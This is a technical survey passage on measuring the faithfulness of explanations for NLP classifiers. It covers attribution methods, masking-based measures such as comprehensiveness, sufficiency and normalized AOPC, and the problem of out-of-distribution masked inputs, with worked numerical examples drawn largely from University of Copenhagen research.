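# Evaluating the faithfulness of explanations in Copenhagen NLP research

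## Explanations, faithfulness and the attribution methods under test

A language model computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave one answer rather than another. Explainability methods give reasons that people can understand, such as a list of important words or a sentence of justification. But an explanation may point to words that had no influence on the output, or give an argument that played no part in producing it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Since 2020, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) at the University of Copenhagen have built tests of faithfulness, first for methods that mark important words and later for explanations that models write themselves.

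### One prediction, three explanations

Much of this research uses natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as an entailment of the premise, a contradiction of it, or neutral. In the dataset e-SNLI, human annotators have also marked the words that justify each correct label. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from e-SNLI in which the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The annotators marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the grounds for the correct label, contradiction.

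If a model predicts contradiction for this pair, an explanation of the prediction could take any of the following forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Highlight explanation | "stick", "empty-handed" |
| Natural language explanation | "A person who holds a stick is not empty-handed." |
| Chain of thought | "The premise has an adult with a stick in hand. The hypothesis has an adult with nothing in hand. Both cannot be true of one person at one moment, so the answer is contradiction." |

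A highlight explanation consists of selected input words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the simplest version as a list of numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), one for each of the *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input. For word pairs, the list becomes a square table, where *a*ᵢⱼ is the estimated contribution of the interaction between tokens *i* and *j*. For phrase pairs, it becomes a set of pairs, each with a weight. In the example, a word pair would link "stick" to "empty-handed", and a phrase pair would link "holds a stick" to "walking away, empty-handed". Separate word scores leave out such links, which matter here because neither sentence contains the contradiction on its own.

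A natural language explanation (NLE) is a free-text reason that a model gives for its own prediction. It can use words and background knowledge that the input lacks. Sun sorts systems that produce NLEs by the order in which they generate the label and the explanation. Some predict a label from the input and then generate an explanation from both. Others generate the explanation first and infer the label from it, and a third group learns to produce the label and explanation within one shared model. The order matters for faithfulness because an explanation generated after the label cannot have influenced it, and can at best accurately report a prediction already made.

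A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it mainly to improve accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. The steps can influence the answer because they precede it, but they need not. Sun notes that even a coherent chain may rationalise an answer after the fact.

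### Faithfulness and plausibility

All the explanations in the table would satisfy most readers, so they are plausible. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the model had learned from its training data that a hypothesis with a word like "empty-handed" is nearly always a contradiction, and that it ignored the premise. The NLE would then be true and sensible but unfaithful, because the stick had nothing to do with the prediction. A highlight on "empty-handed" alone would be faithful, even though it would look incomplete to a reader.

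In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused plausibility with faithfulness and that this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a person will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also pointed to systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people have written. This training rewards text that resembles human reasons, but it doesn't tie the text to the classifier's computation.

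Sun treats utility as a further property. An explanation has utility if it helps people reach some goal, such as deciding when to rely on a model's prediction. A useful explanation can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the specific highlights were random.

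### Why every test is a proxy

Most NLP systems can be checked against known correct answers, but faithfulness evaluations have none. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot provide them, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations. Human rationales, the input words that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label, are no substitute because they record why a label is right. The model may have reached the same label for other reasons, or predicted a wrong label, which needs explaining as much as a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human judgement or human-provided labels in any evaluation of faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues measure how well attribution methods agree with human rationales, but they report that agreement separately from faithfulness.

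A researcher with access to a neural network can inspect every parameter and intermediate value, but a complete record of the arithmetic is not an explanation. A shorter account requires deciding which parts of the arithmetic count as the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process and no agreed way to compare two such processes. They found separate tests instead, which they traced to three assumptions.

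The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always produce the same outputs. The assumption is doubtful. Atanasova and colleagues note that similar predictions can come from different reasoning paths, so they compare the models' internal activations instead.

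The prediction assumption applies the same idea to one model and two inputs. Under this assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them in similar ways. A researcher can then alter an input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and check whether the explanation does too. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.

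Tests that delete words rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. If this is true, erasing the highest-scoring words should change the model's decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring words should not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the most common measures in this literature, formalise that expectation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without endorsing it, and the e-SNLI pair shows why one might doubt it. The stick in the premise contradicts the hypothesis only because the hypothesis contains "empty-handed", so the importance of each phrase depends on the presence of the other.

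A test built on any of these assumptions measures faithfulness only as far as the assumption holds, so when a method fails, either the explanation or the assumption may be at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of judging explanations as faithful or not. Their reason was that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs and a determined researcher will always find a counterexample. The Copenhagen tests follow this advice in that they produce scores, but interpreting those scores still requires an assumption about what they measure.

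Researchers have since built artificial settings in which they know in advance how the model must have reached its answer. Sun describes several for chains of thought and cautions that their ground truth is specific to the task. In Sun's account of the field in 2026, validating faithfulness remains an open problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

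### The Copenhagen papers

Most of the work comes from Pepa Atanasova and from CopeNLU, the natural language understanding group that Isabelle Augenstein leads at the University of Copenhagen. Atanasova was first author of the 2020 study and later supervised doctoral research with Augenstein. Christina Lioma and Jakob Grue Simonsen, of the same computer science department, co-authored the 2020 study. Maria Maistro, another Copenhagen researcher, worked with Joakim Edin and others to correct a widely used masking measure, and served on the committee that assessed Sun's thesis.

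The 2020 study compared attribution methods on three text classification tasks. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), includes both that study and a follow-up that used three of its measures, including faithfulness, as additional training signals. In 2023, Atanasova, Oana-Maria Camburu and others proposed two faithfulness tests for natural language explanations, and Sagnik Ray Choudhury and colleagues published a method for extracting phrase pairs. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein then compared words, word pairs and phrase pairs within one framework, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in conference proceedings in 2025. Of two papers from 2026, one checks whether highlights show how a model used the context it received, and the other trains models to improve on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and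 observes the effect on the others. Both are part of Sun's thesis, submitted on 31 July 2026.

### How the attribution methods score words

An attribution method scores each input word for its importance to a model's output. Researchers also call these scores saliency scores, and the highest-scoring words make up a highlight explanation. Each method in the 2020 study takes a trained model, one input and one class, such as "contradiction", and returns a score for every token. Atanasova and colleagues applied the methods to three kinds of classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short windows of neighbouring words; an LSTM, which processes words in sequence; and BERT, a Transformer with 110 million parameters. All three are small by 2026 standards, but researchers have since adapted the same families of methods to the larger models that generate text.

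**Gradient-based methods** use the slope of the model's output. A classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient consists of one slope for every number in the embedding: how fast the score for the class would rise if that number rose slightly and everything else stayed put. The method called Saliency uses these slopes directly. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation of a software library that implements all the methods discussed here, explains the idea as a straight-line approximation of the network. Near the input *x*, a small change *d* in the embeddings moves the output *f* by roughly the gradient *g* times that change:

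*f*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *g* · *d*

The larger the slope, the more the output depends on that number, at least for small changes.

InputXGradient multiplies each slope by the input value, so it can rank inputs differently from Saliency. In a linear model with output 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 2, the slopes are 3 and 0.5, so Saliency ranks *x*₁ first. The products are 0.3 and 1.0, so InputXGradient ranks *x*₂ first. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while InputXGradient measures how much of the output each input supplied. Both are reasonable meanings of "important". In a linear model the products add up exactly to the output, apart from any constant term, but in a neural network they only approximate it.

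Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient calculation, which runs backwards from a network's output to its input. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation lets only non-negative gradients through on the way back. This removes influences that would lower the class score through those units, so the result mainly shows what raised the score. The technique comes from work on convolutional networks but also runs on others. In a network without ReLUs, it yields the ordinary gradient. BERT's layers use a different function, GELU, so there is little reason to expect Saliency and Guided Backpropagation to produce different gradients there.

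**Perturbation-based methods** change the input and observe the output, so they don't need access to the model's internals. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a baseline value, which is zero in the 2020 study, and records how much the output changes. If replacing "empty-handed" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.95 to 0.40, the word receives a score of 0.55.

Occlusion can underrate words that carry the same information. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative if it contains at least one of the words "boring" and "dull", and 0.1 if it contains neither. When a review contains both, removing either word leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives each a score of zero, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.1.

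Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this result by averaging each word's contribution over different orders. For each order, the method starts from the baseline and adds the words one by one. A word's contribution is the change in the output when it is added. If "boring" is added first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so it contributes 0.8 and "dull" then contributes nothing. If "dull" is added first, it contributes the 0.8. The average over both orders gives each word a score of 0.4, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.8.

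The number of orders grows very quickly with length. An e-SNLI test item averages about 27 tokens, which have roughly 10²⁸ possible orders. Shapley Value Sampling therefore draws a fixed number of random orders and averages over them. It still needs much more computation than Saliency, because it runs the model again for every word in every order drawn, while Saliency needs only one forward and one backward pass. On e-SNLI with BERT, Atanasova and colleagues counted about twelve times as many operations for Occlusion as for Saliency, and about 330 times as many for Shapley Value Sampling.

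LIME is the simplification-based method in the study. It creates many altered versions of one input, for text usually by leaving out words, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output from which words are present, and uses the coefficients as the word scores. LIME alters inputs much as Occlusion does, but its scores come from the linear model, so their quality depends on how well a linear model can approximate the original near that input.

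The film review shows what can go wrong, because no linear formula can express that either word alone is enough. There are four versions of the input: with both words, with either one, and with neither. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each word present. The scores of 0.4 happen to match the Shapley values, but the formula gives the full review a "probability" of 1.1, where the model's output was 0.9, and gives the version with neither word 0.3, where the output was 0.1.

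### From a list of slopes to one score per word

Occlusion, Shapley Value Sampling and LIME produce one number per word, while the gradient-based methods produce one for every dimension of the word's embedding, which is 768 for BERT. The gradient-based numbers then have to be combined into a single score per word, and Atanasova and colleagues found that earlier studies had done this in different ways. They tested the two most common, the mean (μ) and the L2 norm (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

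The choice can reverse the ranking of two words. The following figures are invented, with embeddings of only two dimensions.

| | "stick" | "adult" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Gradient | (0.80, −0.78) | (0.05, 0.07) |
| Saliency, average | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| Embedding × gradient | (0.40, −0.39) | (0.030, 0.028) |
| InputXGradient, average | 0.005 | 0.029 |
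| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.56 | 0.04 |

For "stick" the average is (0.80 − 0.78) / 2 = 0.01, and the L2 norm is √(0.80² + 0.78²) ≈ 1.12. Using the same gradients, "adult" is six times as important as "stick" by the average, but "stick" is about thirteen times as important as "adult" by the norm.

The reversal occurs because the average of the slopes measures the effect of raising every dimension of the embedding by the same amount. If both numbers for "stick" rise by 0.1, the output changes by only 0.002. If the first rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the output changes by 0.158. The L2 norm captures this sensitivity because it is the slope in the steepest direction, whichever direction that is. A uniform rise has no special meaning in an embedding, so there is little reason to prefer the average as a measure of importance.

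The effect grows with the number of dimensions. If all 768 slopes of a word have a size of 0.1 and half of them are negative, their average is zero, while the norm is 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. Atanasova and colleagues made a similar conjecture to explain their poor results with averaged InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation. They suggested that averaging so many values smooths out the differences, while the L2 norm amplifies them.

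Averaging has some merit for InputXGradient. In a linear model, the sum of the products is the word's actual contribution to the output, and the average is that sum divided by the number of dimensions. When the products for "stick" cancel, replacing the word's embedding with zeros would hardly change the output under the linear approximation. This result is meaningful but only as good as the approximation, which is reliable for small changes, and replacing an embedding with zeros is a large change. The average also keeps its sign, so unlike the L2 norm, which is never negative, it can separate words that support a class from words that count against it.

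Slopes cancel in an average only when they have opposite signs, and an implementation can remove the signs before averaging. By default, Captum returns the absolute values of the gradients for Saliency. For "stick" the absolute values are 0.80 and 0.78, and their average is 0.79, well above the 0.06 of "adult". Taking absolute values would explain why, in the 2020 results, averaging barely affected Saliency on BERT but did great damage to Guided Backpropagation, although the two methods should start from nearly the same slopes in that model.

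Each gradient-based method has two versions, which brings the total from six methods to nine. Atanasova and colleagues added random word scores as a baseline to test whether each method ranked words better than chance.

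## The masking test of faithfulness

Most tests of attribution methods, including the one Atanasova and colleagues used in 2020, remove words according to their attribution scores and measure how the model's output changes. The tests differ in how many words they remove, what they replace them with and how they measure the change. Each of these choices can affect a method's score.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

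DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that became standard. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the full input *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

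Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the e-SNLI pair about the adult with the stick, and the highlighted words are "stick" and "empty-handed". If the probability falls to 0.35 without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the two words alone give a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the prediction depended more on the highlighted words. Lower sufficiency is better because it means the highlighted words alone come closer to reproducing the prediction.

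The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a highlight that is sufficient in the ordinary sense gets a low score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reverses the sign so that higher is better. Readers who compare scores across papers therefore have to check whether higher or lower is better in each one.

Both measures need a highlight, but an attribution method scores every word. DeYoung and colleagues first took as many top-scoring words as the annotators had marked on average in that dataset. They also measured the change for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and averaged the results, to avoid depending on one cut-off. They called this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), adapting a measure from image classification. Their baseline gave the words random scores.

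On e-SNLI, with a classifier that combined BERT and an LSTM, they found the following.

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The classifier uses attention weights to combine information from different words. These weights did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness but clearly worse on sufficiency, so the two measures can disagree about how good a method is. LIME did best on both, but part of its lead may come from its design, since it also computes its scores by deleting words.

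DeYoung and colleagues called their metrics a starting point and described the measurement of faithfulness as an open question.

### AUC-TP

To avoid choosing a single percentage of words to mask, Atanasova and colleagues used the area under the threshold-performance curve (AUC-TP). For each attribution method, they ranked the words of every test input by score, replaced the top 10% with a mask token (a placeholder for a missing word), and measured the model's performance on the altered test set. They repeated this at 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, plotted performance against the share of masked words, and computed the area under the curve.

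The following figures are invented. Performance is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Words masked (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ranking A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F1, ranking B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

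Both curves start at 0.90, with the text intact, and end at 0.20, with every word masked. Ranking A puts the important words first, so performance drops early. With straight lines between neighbouring points, the area under the curve is 30 for ranking A and 57 for ranking B. The area of lost performance, between each curve and a flat line at 0.90, is 60 for A and 33 for B. Ranking A is better on both measures, but its score is the lower one on the first and the higher one on the second.

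The 2020 paper contains both versions. Its formula subtracts performance on the masked text from performance on the full text, which gives the lost area, so higher is better. But in the appendix's results table, lower scores are better according to the caption, and the smallest value is in bold, so the reported numbers are presumably areas under the remaining performance. On e-SNLI with BERT, a random ranking scored 56.05 and the L2 version of InputXGradient scored 37.05.

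The random ranking matters because deleting words damages a text even when the words are unimportant. A steep fall in performance is evidence for a method only if performance falls less steeply under a random ranking.

Unlike the probability-based measures, AUC-TP misses changes in probability that don't change the predicted label. For example, if masking lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.95 to 0.60, the F1 score stays the same. AUC-TP also depends on the correct labels. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "neutral" and masking the words behind this error changes the prediction to the correct "contradiction". Performance then rises, so the ranking scores worse even though it found the words that mattered. This should have a limited effect when a model is usually right, as BERT was on e-SNLI, but a larger one on a harder task.

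### The range of AOPC depends on the model

AOPC averages changes in probability instead, but its values have no fixed scale. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the highest and lowest possible scores differ between models, even on the same input. They used a version that removes all *N* words one at a time. For a model *f*, an input *x* and an order of removal *o*, it is:

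AOPC(*f*, *x*, *o*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the first *i* words of *o*)], summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same calculation, except that comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring words first and sufficiency removes the lowest-scoring words first. The highest AOPC that any order can reach is therefore the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency.

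Edin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with four toy models. Each takes four inputs that are either present (1) or absent (0):

*f*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

*f*₂ = 0.0*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

*f*₃ = 0.7(*x*₁ OR *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ OR *x*₄)

*f*₄ = 0.7(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ AND *x*₄)

With all four inputs present, every model outputs 1. The first two models are linear, so their coefficients are the true importance scores, and an explanation that lists them is perfectly faithful. Calculating comprehensiveness for *f*₁ starts with removing *x*₄, which lowers the output by 0.4. Also removing *x*₂ brings the total loss to 0.7, then *x*₁ brings it to 0.9 and *x*₃ to 1.0. These four losses average 0.75. The same calculation for *f*₂ gives losses of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and *f*₂ scores higher only because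 it relies mostly on one input.

The OR and AND models have no single list of true scores, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal to find the limits.

| Model | Losses in the highest-scoring order | Highest AOPC | Losses in the lowest-scoring order | Lowest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| *f*₂ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
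| *f*₃ (OR) | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| *f*₄ (AND) | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

Removing the first member of a pair leaves the OR model's output unchanged, as with "boring" and "dull" in the film review, but it removes the pair's entire contribution to the AND model's output. As a result, even the worst possible ranking for *f*₄ has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible ranking for *f*₃ (0.60).

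A short highlight can explain a model that relies on few words. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable, but they argue that researchers should measure it separately rather than let it improve the faithfulness score. They could use, for instance, the entropy of the importance scores (how evenly they spread over the inputs). Otherwise a training method that made a model rely on fewer words would seem to make its explanations more faithful.

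Comparing models by AUC-TP has a related problem, because the models start from different levels of performance. On e-SNLI, BERT had an F1 score of 0.892 and the CNN had 0.768. With the L2 version of InputXGradient, the reported areas are 37.05 for BERT and 31.55 for the CNN, so the CNN's explanations look more faithful because its area is lower. If these are areas under remaining F1, the areas of lost F1 are about 52 for BERT and 45 for the CNN, which favours BERT. The two versions of AUC-TP always rank methods the same way within one model, but they can rank models differently.

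### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues proposed rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The result is 1 for the best possible comprehensiveness and 0 for the best possible sufficiency. The perfect explanations of *f*₁ and *f*₂ now both receive a comprehensiveness of 1.

The correction also changes how mistakes affect the score. Suppose an attribution method swaps the two most important inputs of each linear model. The raw comprehensiveness falls from 0.75 to 0.725 for *f*₁ and from 0.90 to 0.775 for *f*₂, so the explanation of *f*₂ still has the higher raw score. After normalisation, *f*₁ gets (0.725 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 0.90 and *f*₂ gets (0.775 − 0.35) / 0.55 ≈ 0.77. This order is more sensible, because confusing coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 is a smaller mistake than confusing 0.7 and 0.2.

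The exact version of the measure finds the limits by trying every order. The number of orders grows from 24 for four words to about 479 million for twelve, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising orders. To find the upper limit, the algorithm tries each word as the first removal and keeps the *B* candidates with the largest total loss. It extends each of these with every remaining word in turn, keeps the best *B* again, and repeats this until no words remain. A second run finds the lower limit by keeping the candidates with the smallest total loss.

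Ordinary AOPC needs *N* runs of the model, while beam search needs about *B* × *N*². With *B* = 5, beam search on BERT took around one minute for a 100-word input and about ten minutes for a 512-token input, using an A100 graphics processor. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and inputs.

Beam search can miss the best order and so underestimate the upper limit or overestimate the lower one, in which case a method could in principle score above 1 or below 0. Edin and colleagues suggest choosing *B* by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in AG-News have an effect only when removed together. This would be hard for a small beam to detect, as the OR model illustrates. No first removal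 changes that model's output, so the search has no basis for choosing among them.

### How much normalisation changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available classifiers built on BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and GPT-2. They used data from Yelp, IMDB and SST-2, which contain reviews labelled by sentiment, and from AG-News and SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI extends. They applied eight attribution methods. Three, InputXGradient, Occlusion and LIME, also appear in the 2020 Copenhagen study. The others were Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, KernelSHAP, attention weights and DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers of a Transformer.

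They first computed exact limits for 339 Yelp reviews of at most twelve words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The limits also varied between reviews for each model.

They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

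| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the rankings of models more than the rankings of methods. A coefficient of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs changed places, while 0.97 means that hardly any did. Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, the ranking of models stayed the same and the ranking of methods changed somewhat. SNLI and AG-News had only three models each, so a single swapped pair has a large effect on their model-ranking coefficients.

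The method rankings are stable largely because of the formula. For one model and one input, normalisation subtracts a constant and divides by another, which cannot change the order of the methods. The order can change only in the average over many inputs, because normalisation gives inputs with a narrow range as much weight as inputs with a wide one. The missing normalisation is therefore a modest problem for a study like the 2020 comparison, which mainly compared methods on a given model. It is a much more serious problem for claims that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models without correcting for the range.

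Large differences remained after the correction. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods less well, such as the assumption that words contribute independently, but they did not test this.

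### Masked text as unfamiliar input

The masking test has a more basic weakness. A sentence with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in most classifiers' training data. A fall in performance might therefore come from the strangeness of the input and not from the loss of information, a common concern that Sara Hooker and colleagues raised in work on image classifiers. Normalisation cannot fix this, because its limits come from the same masked texts as the scores.

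Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument was incomplete. For a particular trained model, they argued, replacing the words clearly causes the fall. Their own objection was that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers with which training began.

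Their example is a BERT model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the test replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs. The input is then just the mask token, which never occurred in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it is arbitrary. Yet every importance score depends on that output. If one training run gives the lone mask a 0.9 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.1, the word "good" will seem unimportant in the first model and decisive in the second, even if both classify every real word identically.

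Hase and colleagues also measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and SST-2, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of removing them:

- replacing the word with the mask token
- blocking the model's attention to the word
- cutting the word out and closing the gap
- setting the word's embedding to zero
- averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes from a language model

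Using the mask token and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token, although the same words were missing. Anyone who tests faithfulness with zeros would mistake that extra drop for evidence about the words.

Edin and colleagues followed this advice and used the mask token, but GPT-2 has none, so they used its end-of-sequence token instead. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar to each other. Edin and colleagues suspect that an end-of-sequence token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model even when it replaces an unimportant word.

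### Retraining, soft erasure and training with masks

One response is to retrain the model after masking. ROAR, the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest and trains a new model on the altered data. Masked inputs are then normal for that model, so a fall in performance reflects missing information. But *EvalAttAI* (2023), a study of explanations for image classifiers, objects that retraining changes the parameters, so the test no longer evaluates an explanation on the model it was meant to explain. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can judge only a large set of explanations together, not the explanation of a single prediction. The retrained model may also learn to use words that the original ignored, particularly where several words carry the same information.

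Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, changed how words are masked. They observed that standard comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words alike, even if one has a score of 0.9 and another 0.3. Their soft erasure removes a random part of each word's embedding, and the word's score determines how much. For soft comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of the numbers in its embedding, and one with a score of 0.3 loses about 30%. Soft sufficiency reverses these shares, so important words keep most of their embedding.

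Zhao and Aletras report that the soft measures are more consistent than the hard ones at giving better scores to more faithful explanations. Soft erasure also uses the whole list of scores and needs no cut-off. It only partly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because an embedding with most of its numbers missing is unfamiliar too. Researchers have since applied both soft measures to larger models that generate text. *Noiser* (2025) adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency into a single faithfulness score, which makes sense only if higher is better for both. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports both hard and soft versions and treats lower soft sufficiency as better.

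The most direct solution is to train the model on masked text from the start and use that same model for the task. Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. They add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words. The training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

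Andreas Madsen and colleagues, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), found much the same with a similar procedure, masked fine-tuning. When they masked every word, models with ordinary training did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common class. No method can beat that rule without seeing any words, so the models were responding to the masks themselves. Masked fine-tuning raised their performance to the level of the rule without reducing it on normal text, although training took up to about twice as long and was unstable on two tasks.

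This kind of training gives the model's output on masked text a clearer meaning, because the output becomes an estimate of the label from the remaining words, based on examples with similar gaps.

It can also change which attribution method looks best. The following figures from Hase and colleagues are sufficiency scores on SNLI, in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

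| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

Anchors did better than LIME with ordinary training but worse with Counterfactual Training. Random search found sets of words that fully preserved the ordinary model's confidence, but it could not once the model had learned from masked text. Hase and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to obtain, because they more often push the model to extreme confidence in one direction or the other.

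Their study is one of the eleven that Edin and colleagues criticise for comparing models. The criticism applies to the general worsening of the scores, because the two kinds of training produce models with different attainable ranges. The result for random search suggests that the range did shift. The reversal between LIME and Anchors is harder to explain this way, although each method was explaining a different model in each column.

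Neither kind of mask training helps with a model that someone else has already trained and put into use. A researcher can retrain it to accept masks, which makes its explanations easier to test, but the retrained model is no longer the one people are using.

### What sufficiency captures

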